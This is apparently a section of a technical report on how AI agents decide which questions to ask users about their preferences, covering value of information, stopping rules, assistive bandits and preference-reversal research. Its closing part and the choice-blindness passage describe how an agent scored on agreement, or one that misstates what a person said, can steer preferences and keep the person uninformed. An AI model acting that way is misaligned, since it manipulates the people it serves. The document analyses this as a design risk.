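*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain the standard criterion in preference learning and uses it to choose questions for every rival method in its main comparison. Other researchers have worked on making it practical. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives a way to sample plausible neural networks, so an agent can estimate information gain even when θ is all the weights of a network. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) calculates the most informative comparison directly instead of choosing from a list of candidates.

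The list of candidate questions can matter a lot, since the agent can't ask a question that isn't on it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) changes both the setting and the options to build more revealing comparisons. In tests with ten simulated people, its questions had higher information gain over the first ten rounds than those of competing methods. The error in the inferred preferences was 84 per cent smaller than the best competitor's on a grid map and 97 per cent smaller on real street maps. But the agent's choice of actions improved by only 5 percentage points on the grid map and 1 on the street maps. On the street maps, it was already about 90 per cent accurate before asking anything, because almost any plausible preferences would have sent it towards the destination. Most of what it learned there made no difference to the route.

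In a later study of the method, *CRED* (2026), 25 people rated how easy it was to choose between the options. The typical rating was 6.0 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5.0 for two other ways of generating questions.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision-based score in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Agents built on language models used the score to decide whether a question was worth the person's effort. They matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules, by up to 1.36 units of utility when the penalty for asking was high. This shows that the score can replace a threshold that someone would otherwise have to adjust for each task. But the comparison with hand-tuned rules doesn't show how the score would do against information gain. The two would differ most when some mistakes are much worse than others and the agent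 can ask only a few questions.

### The best question can be a shortlist

An agent can show the person a few options and let them pick, rather than ask about preferences in the abstract. The shortlist should include something the person will like, and the agent should learn something from their choice. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that under certain conditions the agent doesn't have to compromise between these goals, because the best shortlist of a given size to recommend is also the best question of that size, as measured by value of information.

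Suppose the agent can show two trains. The two with the highest expected value are both cheap, one with a window seat and one with an aisle seat. Offering them reduces the expected loss from 2.5 units to 2.0, because the person can choose the seat but not the fare. Offering a cheap train and a fast one reduces it to 0.5. That is the best pair to choose from, and when the person chooses, the agent also learns the answer to the fare question, which is worth 2 units.

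This holds in general because, for any question that asks the person to choose from k options, there is a shortlist that is at least as good to choose from. The shortlist contains what the agent would recommend after each possible answer. Someone who takes the best item on it does at least as well as someone who answers the question and accepts the recommendation, because that recommendation is on the shortlist. A shortlist is also worth at least as much when the agent treats it as a question, since the agent can always give the person whatever they picked. So no question can be worth more than the best shortlist of the same size.

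The proof assumes that the agent asks one question and then decides. The result is exact if people make no mistakes. It is also exact if people choose each wrong option with the same small probability, provided that the agent may use a shorter list. Under the noisy choice model, using the best shortlist as a question loses at most 0.279/β units of value with two options and 0.463/β with three.

With β = 1, that limit is small compared with the 2 units at stake in the fare question. With β = 0.2, it is 1.4 units, more than the roughly 0.8 units the fare question is worth, so the guarantee is useless. Such a loss occurs in one of the paper's examples, where answers are very noisy. The best pair to recommend was worth 0.005 as a question, while a different pair was worth 0.020.

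The result also holds in only one direction, since a perfect question can be a poor shortlist. In another of the paper's examples, some of a shop's customers care only about a laptop's speed and the others only about its battery life. A customer's choice between any two of the shop's four laptops reveals which they care about. But offering the two models that balance speed and battery life gives customers an average value of 0.6, while offering the fastest model and the one with the longest battery life gives 1.0. Many recommendation systems show the items that score best on average, which here would be the balanced pair.

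The main benefit for a designer is less computing. The agent can score a shortlist by looking only at the items on it, but to score a question by its value, it has to find the best decision after every possible answer. With 1,000 trains, scoring the shortlist takes about 1,000 times less work. The agent can reduce the work further by building the list one item at a time, adding whichever item helps most each time. If people make no mistakes, this method achieves at least 75 per cent of the best possible value for pairs and at least 63 per cent for lists of any length. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses it to help people find acceptable ways of reversing a decision that an algorithm has made about them. The best question also never needs an imaginary option, so the agent can ask only about trains that actually run.

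### Forms of question

A choice between options is only one way to ask, and each form limits what the person can tell the agent.

| Form | Example | What the answer can tell the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between options | "The slow train for £20 or the fast one for £45?" | At most 1 bit with two options |
| Approval | "Shall I book the 9.15?" | At most 1 bit, about one option |
| Question about a feature | "Does it matter whether you have to change?" | Something that applies to many trains |
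| Request for a demonstration | "Could you book this one while I watch?" | A lot, but mixed with habits and mistakes |
| Open question | "What matters to you on this trip?" | Possibly something the designer left out of θ |

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) studied the forms of question people use when they are learning. Twelve participants watched videos of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles like a sandwich, and could ask any questions before and while trying the task themselves. Each participant asked roughly 41 questions. Of these, 82 per cent were about features, for example whether the top circle had to be green. Another 14 per cent were about whether an action was right, and only 4 per cent were requests for a demonstration. Most of the questions could be answered yes or no.

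People rarely asked outright what values a feature could take. They usually proposed a value and asked whether it was necessary or allowed, or asked whether the feature mattered. The researchers had told them not to ask what the tasks were for, so we can't tell from this study how often people would ask about someone's purpose.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. The robot asked each of them two questions of each form:

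| | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Judged smartest by | Judged easiest by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 people | 10 people |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 people | 5 people |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 people | 3 people |

Only the result for smartness was statistically significant. The robot always asked about features while learning to pour the drink and always asked for approval while learning to pour cereal, so some of the differences may come from the skill rather than the type of question. The approval questions took longest to ask because the robot had to perform the whole movement first, which an agent that books trains wouldn't have to do.

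The study also shows that a yes-or-no answer can leave out conditions. One participant answered "yes" but wrote in the questionnaire that this would work only with a full box of cereal. Some participants kept such details to themselves because they didn't think the robot would understand. An agent that can handle answers like "it depends" should say so when it asks.

The agent learns something general from a feature question, but the person has to understand what the feature means. Four of the 18 participants had trouble with the first feature question, and the experimenter had to step in. One solution is to name the feature and then ask for comparisons, as Merker and colleagues did.

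A question can also ask for an amount, such as how cheap the slow train would have to be for the person to take it. *QUIVER* estimates that adjusting one quantity in this way gives about twice as much information as a comparison, for roughly 15 per cent more effort. The doubling comes from the paper's noise model, which assumes that people set the amount with the same precision however hard the trade-off is.

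Demonstrations take the most effort, but even one can save many questions. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, an agent that saw one demonstration and then asked for 10 comparisons learned as much as it would have from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. For a robot arm, three demonstrations were worse than one because good demonstrations were hard to produce.

They also compared two ways of teaching a real robot arm, in a study with 15 people. Participants significantly preferred one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons to five demonstrations alone, and thought the arm did the task better after the first method. The participants didn't find that method significantly easier, partly because each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate.

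Bıyık and colleagues argue that an agent should collect demonstrations before asking questions, because a demonstration is equally informative at any point, while the agent can choose better questions once it has seen one. Their proof is sound for a single question, but for a series it needs a guarantee about picking the best question each time, and they say no such guarantee exists. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

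Open questions are the hardest to score, because the agent would have to predict answers that could be about anything. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) notes that information gain needs a defined target and value of information needs a defined decision, while an open-ended conversation may have neither. If θ contains only a fare and a seat, the agent will give "Is there anything else I should know?" a low score, even though it may be the only question that leads the traveller to mention their noon meeting. A designer who suspects that θ is incomplete may have to include an open question whatever its score, preferably early enough for the answer to change what the agent asks next.

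## Deciding whether to ask and when to stop

Even the best question an agent can find may not be worth the interruption. To decide, the agent subtracts the cost of asking from the expected value of information. If c(q) is what query q costs the person, in the same units as the harm of a wrong decision, the agent looks for the query with the highest

EVOI(q) − c(q)

and asks it if the result is above zero. It then updates its belief on the answer and makes the comparison again. When no query passes, it stops asking and acts.

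In the train example, each question subtracts 1 unit of value. The answer about the fare is worth 2 units and the answer about the seat is worth 0.5, so the agent should ask about the fare and guess the seat.

| What the agent asks | Expected loss from wrong guesses | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Seat only | 2.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Fare only | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
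| Both | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |

Asking both questions beats asking none, so a designer who tested only those two versions would conclude that the agent should ask about everything.

Asking about the fare is worthwhile only if the answer is reliable enough. If the person gives the right answer only 90 per cent of the time, the question is worth exactly 1 unit and the agent gains nothing by asking. The same is true if the agent is already 90 per cent sure that the person wants the cheap fare.

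Many designers use a simpler rule and have the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the agent would ask about the seat (50 per cent confident) and guess the fare (80 per cent confident), which is the worst option in the table.

### Questions that pay off only together

Under the rule so far, the agent judges one question at a time, and this can make it stop too early. Suppose the railway sells a special ticket that is worth 12 units to the person if they can leave before seven and return the same day. Otherwise they lose 16 units, because the railway doesn't give refunds. The agent gives each condition a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent.

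If the agent buys the ticket without asking, the expected result is 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 16 = −9, so it doesn't buy. If it asks about one condition and hears "yes", the expected result of buying is still negative, at 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 16 = −2. If it hears "no", buying would certainly lose 16. Neither answer changes the decision, so each question is worth 0 and costs 1, and the agent never asks.

But an agent that knew both answers would buy the ticket a quarter of the time and gain 12 units each time, an average of 3. It needs the second answer only if the first is "yes", so the expected cost of asking is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which leaves the person an average net gain of 1.5. Asking both questions regardless would cost 2 and leave a net gain of 1. If one condition were less likely to hold than the other, the agent should ask about that one first, since a "no" makes the second question unnecessary.

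The agent could also ask "Shall I buy this ticket?" That question is worth 3 units, minus 1 for asking it, provided the person knows the ticket's terms and can work out whether they meet them. The difficulty returns when explaining the terms would take longer than asking the two questions.

An agent that looks only one question ahead can still decide correctly in such cases. The two unreliable fare questions in the previous section were also worth nothing separately and 0.625 units together. The agent would need the second only after hearing "fast", which happens 35 per cent of the time, so the expected cost is 1.35 units. That is more than the questions are worth, so the agent is right not to start.

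### Planning the whole conversation

To find plans like the one for the ticket, the agent can treat the conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of acting over time with part of the situation hidden. Here the hidden part is θ. The agent can either ask a query or make its final decision, and the answers are its evidence about θ. With V(b) and b_a as before, the value of the best plan is

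W(b) = max{ V(b), max_q [ Σ P(a | q) · W(b_a) − c(q) ] }

The first term is the value of stopping. The second is the value of asking the best question and then continuing as well as possible, which may mean asking again. Replacing W(b_a) with V(b_a) assumes that the next question will be the last, which gives back the one-question lookahead rule.

We can solve the ticket example by working backwards. After a "yes" to the first question, stopping is worth 0 and asking the second is worth 0.5 × 12 − 1 = 5. After a "no", the agent's best option is to stop, which is worth 0. So asking the first question is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 1.5, and the agent should ask it.

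Looking several questions ahead takes a lot of computing. With ten possible questions and two answers to each, the agent has to consider 20 new beliefs to look one question ahead, 400 to look two ahead and 3.2 million to look five ahead. Solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-complete even when the number of steps is fixed, so computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method for every case. The computing also grows with the number of possible preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a few earlier studies of assistance games used about ten possible values of θ or fewer, on small grids with goals such as collecting lemons.

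A designer can often get most of the benefit by having the agent look two questions ahead, or by scoring a few pairs of questions as if each pair were one query. Either method would be enough in the ticket example. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, looking only one question ahead never does worse on average than not asking, because the agent asks only questions whose expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, though it misses some questions that would have been worth asking.

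### Two stopping rules for robots

*Asking Easy Questions* gives a stopping rule for an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about θ. The agent stops if and only if EIG(q) − c(q) is negative for every query q, where the cost c(q) is also measured in bits. The cost can differ between queries, for example because some take longer to answer or resemble ones the person has already seen.

The paper argues that looking further ahead wouldn't change this decision, which is correct if the agent fixes its questions in advance. Its reasoning is that a series of questions yields at most the sum of what each would yield if the agent asked it first, so if no single question yields enough to be worth asking, no series does either. But an agent that chooses each question after hearing the last answer can skip questions that no longer matter, so a series may be worth starting even when no single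 question is worth asking.

The pushchair example shows the difference. Suppose one traveller in ten has a baby, and parents are evenly divided between four places to keep a pushchair, while anyone else would name a place at random. Asking about the baby yields 0.47 bits of information, and asking about the pushchair yields 0.2. If these are the only two questions and the agent subtracts 0.5 bits for each one it asks, the rule makes it stop, because neither question yields enough on its own. Asking about the baby first, and about the pushchair only after a "yes", would yield 0.67 bits in total, with an expected deduction of 0.55.

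A person's time is also hard to value in bits. If a designer decides that a question must yield more than 0.8 bits to justify the time it takes, the agent asks about the seat, which yields 1 bit, and guesses the fare, which yields 0.72.

In the paper's simulations, the cost favoured comparisons between options that differed mainly in one feature. The researchers set its size by simulating 100 people and finding the point where the agent's accuracy levelled off. When they tested the rule on 100 other simulated people, it stopped the questions close to the best moment in all four tasks. The rule can therefore detect when the agent would learn little from more questions, but a designer still has to decide how much learning justifies a question.

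In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, the agent asks questions while it is acting. At each step, it considers pairs of possible next actions. For each pair, it estimates how much better its next action would be if it knew which of the two the person preferred. It asks about the pair with the largest estimated improvement if that improvement exceeds a threshold c.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car on a crowded motorway, where people had different preferences, such as for lane and following distance. One rival agent asked at random moments, and another asked when it was unsure how good its best action was. The agent with the threshold rule scored significantly better than both and asked fewer questions on average.

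Two shortcuts keep the calculation manageable. The agent judges an action by averaging its value over the possible values of θ, as if the agent would know θ from then on, which is too optimistic. It also assumes it won't ask anything else during the run, which is too pessimistic. The researchers suggest these errors may partly cancel out, because if uncertainty would cause trouble later, the agent will probably ask about it then.

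The threshold c acts as a penalty for asking a question, but nobody measured it. The researchers recommend trying different values until the agent asks the desired number of questions. This makes c a question budget, which is reasonable if the designer knows how many questions people will tolerate.

### A rule for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has no ready-made table of probabilities. In the framework that Dong and colleagues propose, the model supplies the numbers itself:

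1. The model assigns a probability to each possible θ.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how someone with each θ would answer, and re-estimates its probabilities as if it had heard each answer.
4. The agent calculates how much each question would improve its decision and subtracts the cost c.
5. It asks the best question if the result is positive and otherwise makes its decision. A fixed limit prevents it from asking forever.

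The four tasks differed in how much a mistake mattered:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Identify one of 100 animals | 1 if right |
| Medical diagnosis | Identify one of 15 diseases | 10 if right |
| Flight booking | Predict which of three flights someone prefers, given five earlier choices | Depends on the person's preferences |
| Online shopping | Buy the right product from a request with details removed | 0 to 1 |

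The researchers compared the rule with four others: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model judge when it was ready, and asking until its stated confidence reached a threshold. They ran the tests on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two language models from 2025.

One example shows why stakes matter. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 units, and the confidence rule stopped once the model was 90 per cent confident. In the animal game, the value rule stopped after eight questions with the right answer, though the model was only 55 per cent confident. The confidence rule continued to 17 questions. In the diagnosis, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the value rule stopped after 13 with the right one.

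Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's own tables. The tables score animals and diagnoses together and cover 15 different combinations of model, task and cost. The rule falls short in five of them. Three of the shortfalls are small. The other two come from Gemini in the guessing and diagnosis tasks, when questions were expensive:

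| Cost per question | Value rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The largest advantage the paper reports is 1.36 units at a cost of 0.05, but a second table lists it as 0.26 for the same model, task and cost.

At a cost of 0.20, the rule did worse than the best alternative, which was never to ask. An agent with accurate probabilities wouldn't do worse than never asking on average, so the model had probably overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. The rule still did well at lower costs, and the comparison favored the alternatives because the researchers chose the best setting for each of them after seeing the results.

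### Asking first or asking along the way

Dong and colleagues' agent finishes asking before it makes its final decision, while the driving agent asks as it goes. Rohin Shah discussed this choice in a 2022 interview on the TalkRL podcast, in connection with *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a paper on which he was first author. A helpful system can have one module that works out what the person wants and another that then does it. Shah prefers assistance games, where a single strategy covers both asking and acting.

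The main advantage of a single strategy is that the agent can wait to see whether a question matters. Suppose a booking could go wrong in ten ways, such as a cancelled connection, each with a probability of 0.1. If one happens, the agent can respond in two ways, and without asking it would choose the wrong one half the time, making the outcome 10 units worse. The answer is worth 5 units once the problem has happened, but only 0.5 beforehand.

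| | Expected benefit | Expected cost of asking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all ten problems first | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about each problem if it happens | 5 | 1 | 4 |

If the agent has to finish asking before it acts, its best option is to ask about none of them, and the person loses the 4 units.

An agent with a single strategy can also do useful work before it has an answer. It can look up both fares while the traveller decides between them, whereas an agent with separate modules does nothing until the first module has finished. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) likewise says that its method differs from active reward learning because it combines learning with acting, while active reward learning aims only to find out what the person wants.

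Waiting can make a question more burdensome, though. The traveller is looking at the app now and may be in their noon meeting later. Suppose a question imposes a burden of c now or k later, and has probability p of turning out to matter. If the answer would still be worth the later burden, the agent should ask now when c is less than p × k. The fare is certain to matter, so the agent has no reason to delay that question. If another question has an even chance of mattering, and its burden is 1 unit now or 3 during the meeting, the agent should ask now because waiting has an expected burden of 1.5 units.

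### What an interruption costs

All these calculations need a value for c, and answering time is only part of it. For someone who values their time at £30 an hour, the answering times in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment are worth about 3p for an approval question and 20p for a demonstration. If people still find such questions annoying, it is presumably because they have to stop what they are doing and think about something else.

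That matters because several questions can share one interruption. Suppose that in the train example, the interruption accounts for 0.7 of the 1 unit and the reply for 0.3. Once the agent has decided to ask about the fare, also asking about the seat takes only 0.3 more units and is worth 0.5, so it should ask both in the same message. For the special ticket, asking both questions together would take 1.3 units, less than the 1.5 for asking them in turn.

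The effort also depends on what the person has to evaluate. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* includes this effort in its model of how people respond to a proposal, and its agent accounts for it when choosing what to propose. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. They call this a simplification and say that accurately modelling people's mental effort is still a major open problem.

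Fortunately, a designer may not need an accurate figure. In the original train example, where the true cost is 1 unit per question, the agent does the right thing over a fairly wide range:

| Cost the agent assumes | What it asks | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both | 2.0 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | Fare only | 1.5 |
| Above 2 | Nothing | 2.5 |

Dong and colleagues' tables show something similar. They appear to compare an agent that assumed a cost of 0.01 with one that assumed 0.05, each scored at both costs. With Gemini on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, assuming too high a cost reduced the score from 7.38 to 6.01, and assuming too low a cost reduced it from 4.05 to 3.68. The agent that assumed the correct cost scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons across models and tasks. In the other two, the agent that assumed too low a cost scored slightly higher, perhaps because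 looking only one question ahead undervalues the early questions.

When mistakes are serious, it is safer to err towards asking. An agent that overestimates the burden of a question can lose nearly everything at stake in the decision, while one that underestimates it adds at most the true burden of each unnecessary question. But that burden may grow as the questions add up. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent that asks too often can frustrate people and lose their trust. People may also start to answer carelessly, and in the train example, asking about the fare has no benefit if accuracy falls from 100 to 90 per cent.

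Dong and colleagues also say that people should be able to decline a question. Declining gives the agent some evidence about c, the burden of being asked. If a traveller skips every question on weekday mornings and answers them in the evening, the agent can raise its estimate of c for mornings. A single skipped question is much weaker evidence, since the traveller may have been busy or not cared about the fare.

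## Asking someone who is still learning what they want

People often don't know what they want until they have tried it, so an agent can't always treat an answer as a noisy reading of existing preferences, as this report has so far. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan gives the example of durian, a fruit that divides opinion. Someone who has never eaten it can't tell the agent whether they like it, however carefully the agent words the question.

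Someone who is still learning what they want also has a belief about θ, and their answers depend on it. The agent therefore has to track a belief about the person's belief, which is much larger than a belief about θ alone. The agent's actions also matter more, because what it books determines what the person learns next.

### The assistive multi-armed bandit

Chan studied this situation with the *assistive multi-armed bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates, and the player has to find the best one while losing as little as possible on the others. In the version by Chan and colleagues, a person and an agent play together. Each round has three steps:

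1. The person asks for an option, based on what they have tried and how it turned out.
2. The agent sees the request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the result. The agent doesn't see it.

The aim is to keep the total *shortfall* small, meaning the reward lost by not picking the best option every time. The agent makes every choice but has no direct evidence of how good any option is, so it must infer this from the requests.

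If someone already knows what they like and asks for the best option more often than any other, the agent can simply pick whatever they have requested most, and the expected shortfall stays finite however long they play. Even an ideal learner who starts from nothing can't achieve this, because their shortfall grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. An agent helping a learner has no more information than that learner, so it can't do better than an ideal learner would.

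The agent can still succeed in the long run if the person most often asks for the option with the best average reward so far. The agent keeps trying every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise picks the one the person requests most often. These trials make the person's averages accurate, and because the trials become rare, their effect on the average reward shrinks to zero.

The requests must also give the agent enough information. Chan and colleagues prove that to keep the probability of picking a wrong option to at most f, the agent must get at least (1 − f) · log₂N − 1 bits from its requests about which of the N options is best. With 16 options and an error rate of at most 10 per cent, it needs at least 2.6 bits.

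### How early choices mislead an agent

Suppose someone has moved to a new town and makes the same journey every week. The coach is always worth 6 units to them. The train is worth 10 if they get a seat and 4 if it is crowded. The agent thinks the train is equally likely to be crowded half the time, which would make it worth 7 on average, or five times out of six, which would make it worth 5. It is actually crowded half the time, so the train is the better choice.

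The person tries the train in the first week and then asks for whichever of the train and the coach has been better on average. Their first train is crowded, so they ask for the coach from the second week on. One agent uses the noisy choice model with β = 1 and treats every request as a sign of a settled preference. Another accounts for the fact that the person is still learning.

| Requests so far | Belief that the coach is better, if the agent assumes settled preferences | The same belief, if the agent models learning |
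|---|---|---|
| 1 train, 1 coach | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 train, 3 coach | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 1 train, 9 coach | 0.9997 | 0.63 |

All the evidence in these requests comes from one crowded train. The agent that models learning counts that evidence once, while the other agent counts it again with each later request. If the person becomes curious in week 11 and asks for the train again, the other agent will treat the request as a slip and book the coach, preventing them from correcting a mistake they might have corrected on their own.

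The agent that models learning can suggest one more train journey. It currently believes the train is worth 5.75 units on average, so the trial has an expected loss of 0.25 units. The person has a 29 per cent chance of getting a seat. If they got one, their average for the train would rise to 7 and they would ask for it the following week, which would raise the agent's belief in the train from 0.38 to 0.64. Averaged over both outcomes, the trial improves each later journey by 0.083 units, so the expected gain exceeds the loss if the person will make more than three later journeys. The agent that assumes settled preferences assigns no value to a trial, because it assumes the person has nothing to learn.

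Asking "Train or coach?" every week wouldn't help either agent, because the person would honestly say "coach" each time. Asking "How often have you taken the train?" would show how little experience the preference is based on.

Chan and colleagues prove that a person and an agent choosing between one option of known value and one of unknown value can settle permanently on the worse option. This can happen when the person always asks for the option with the best average so far and the agent always picks the person's most frequent request.

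### Who is easy to help

The researchers ran simulations of 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. They trained a separate neural network to help each of several simulated learners, then tested each network with every learner. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learns | Agent knows this | Agent assumes they already know what they like |
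|---|---|---|
| Nearly always asks for the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Asks for each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options they are unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An agent that assumed the learner was noisily optimal did worse than no help in four cases out of five. The agent with the right model did worse than no help in the last row because of imperfect training, since an agent can always avoid doing harm by copying the learner's requests.

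A person who switches options after every disappointment learns poorly alone, because they keep leaving the best option for as long as they play. But they were the easiest to help, because the agent can tell from each request exactly how the last round went. With help, their shortfall was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. A more sensible person who keeps careful averages may ask for the same option after either a good or a bad result, so the agent learns less from each request. Across the strategies tested, the shortfall with help tended to be smaller when the first five requests carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

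The agent can ask "How was it?" after each journey. An honest answer gives the agent the same information as a worse learner's choices would, without the person having to choose badly.

An agent can sometimes help someone even with the wrong model of how they learn. An agent trained to help the first learner in the table also helped the next three, though less than agents made for each of them did. The agent trained on the nearly optimal strategy left almost everyone worse off. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who avoid risk, by letting the agent observe how variable each option is.

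All these people were simulated, and Chan's own later assessment of the work is lukewarm. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, he writes that no one in AI safety has really built on it. He thinks that assistance games proved too hard to apply to large models, and that restricting the project to bandits removed most of what made the original idea interesting. These criticisms concern the work's usefulness and don't undermine its mathematical result. But because the work relies on a neural network, it doesn't explain how to represent what a real person has and hasn't yet discovered, which is what a designer would most like to know.

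### What a learner's choices reveal

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that only watches the person. If the agent knows that the person's average shortfall will shrink to zero, but nothing else about how they learn, it can find the best option about as quickly as they do by assuming that their latest choice is best. In general, though, it can't learn how much better that option is than the others. Someone who always takes the 9.15 may find every other train unbearable or may like all the trains equally. Their choices fit both explanations, so the agent wouldn't know whether another train would do if the 9.15 were cancelled.

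The agent can learn more if the person makes noisy choices based on estimates that become accurate over time. If they take one train 73 per cent of the time and another 27 per cent, and β = 1, the difference in value between the trains is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this estimate improves as the record of choices grows, if the person has tried every option and the agent knows β. They admit that the assumption doesn't fit people especially well. An agent that can ask questions can take a shortcut by asking what the person would take if the 9.15 were full.

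In two papers from the University of Virginia, the agent makes recommendations. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), the person accepts a suggestion unless their experience so far shows that something else is clearly better. The agent therefore learns little from an acceptance but a lot from a rejection, provided the person has enough experience to judge. The agent first collects acceptances. If the person rejects an option during this phase, the agent moves on to another and comes back to the rejected one later. After this phase, it starts ruling options out for good.

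This caution requires many more suggestions. When the agent sees only acceptances and rejections, cutting its chance of a wrong conclusion from 10 to 1 per cent takes about ten times as many suggestions, and the paper proves that no method can avoid this increase. If the agent could see how much the person enjoyed each option, it would need roughly twice as many.

In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the person chooses between two options at a time. Their judgement of an option is reliable only if they have tried similar ones. A small bias in the early recommendations therefore biases what the person learns, which biases their answers and then the next recommendations. They may misjudge the best option, turn it down, and so never discover the mistake.

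The paper's method can still find good recommendations, but its performance depends on how fast the person learns. Halving the average loss takes about four times as many rounds with a fast learner, and about 16 times as many with someone halfway between a fast learner and the point where learning fails altogether.

### People playing with suggestions

*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested an agent's suggestions on 52 people recruited online. Each game had six slot machines and 30 turns. Everyone played alone and with four different agents. When playing with an agent, the person named a machine on each turn, saw which one the agent would pick and then made a final choice.

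| Agent's strategy | Agent's shortfall when playing alone |
|---|---|
| Adds a bonus for machines it has tried less | 23 |
| The same, but the bonus shrinks to zero by the last turn | 22 |
| Picks the best average so far, and at random 10% of the time | 36 |
| Picks at random 90% of the time | 40 |

People playing alone also had a shortfall of 23. With the second agent, they did better than they or the agent did alone. The first agent is almost as good as the second, but people's shortfall was 6 points higher with it. The third agent was far worse by itself, yet people did about as well with it as with the first. The study is small for comparing so many pairs, and the clearest differences are between the better teams and the team with the mostly random agent.

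People switched to the agent's suggestion on the spot only about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly once a game. But the suggestions changed what they did later. People who saw the second agent's suggestions took fewer than 2 turns on average to reach a machine it suggested, while people playing alone took 5.4 turns to reach one it would have suggested. A designer who checks only whether people change their minds immediately would miss most of this influence.

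The best agent also seemed to depend on the person. Pandya and colleagues divided participants by how they explored when alone. Of the 21 who tried everything and then settled, 57 per cent got their best score with the second agent. Of the 31 who kept exploring at the same rate, 39 per cent did best with the third agent and 16 per cent with the second. But the researchers sorted people into these groups by hand after seeing the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data.

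### When the question changes the answer

Psychologists have found that people partly form some of their preferences while answering questions about them, whereas a slot machine's payout odds are set before anyone plays.

In a classic study, *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people compare a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. An agent would reach opposite conclusions about which bet these people preferred depending on whether it asked for a choice or a price. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but still found it when people played for real money.

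In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers gave amounts 57 to 107 per cent higher than the others, although students still ranked related products sensibly. The size of this effect is in doubt, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects when they repeated the procedure with ordinary goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012). Still, an agent should be careful about showing a starting price when it asks how cheap the slow train would have to be.

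An agent can also influence people by telling them what they said. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In a follow-up, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), people who chose again tended to pick the face they had first rejected. If an agent mishears "window" and later says "Since you like the aisle", the person may come to prefer the aisle. Their next answer would then match the agent's mistake, so the usual check for contradictions would miss it.

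These experiments mostly involve things people had no strong reason to care about, so they don't show that someone with a noon meeting can be talked into missing it. The risk is greatest when the person has little experience, which is also when the agent has the most reason to ask.

### How steering can pay

Many systems learn from whether people agree with them. Suppose the agent in the commuting example is scored on the share of its bookings that match the person's request. It gets a perfect score by booking the coach every week from the second week on. If it suggests another train journey, it lowers its score, even though the trial is in the person's interest. The score therefore rewards keeping the person ignorant, even if no one intends to steer them.

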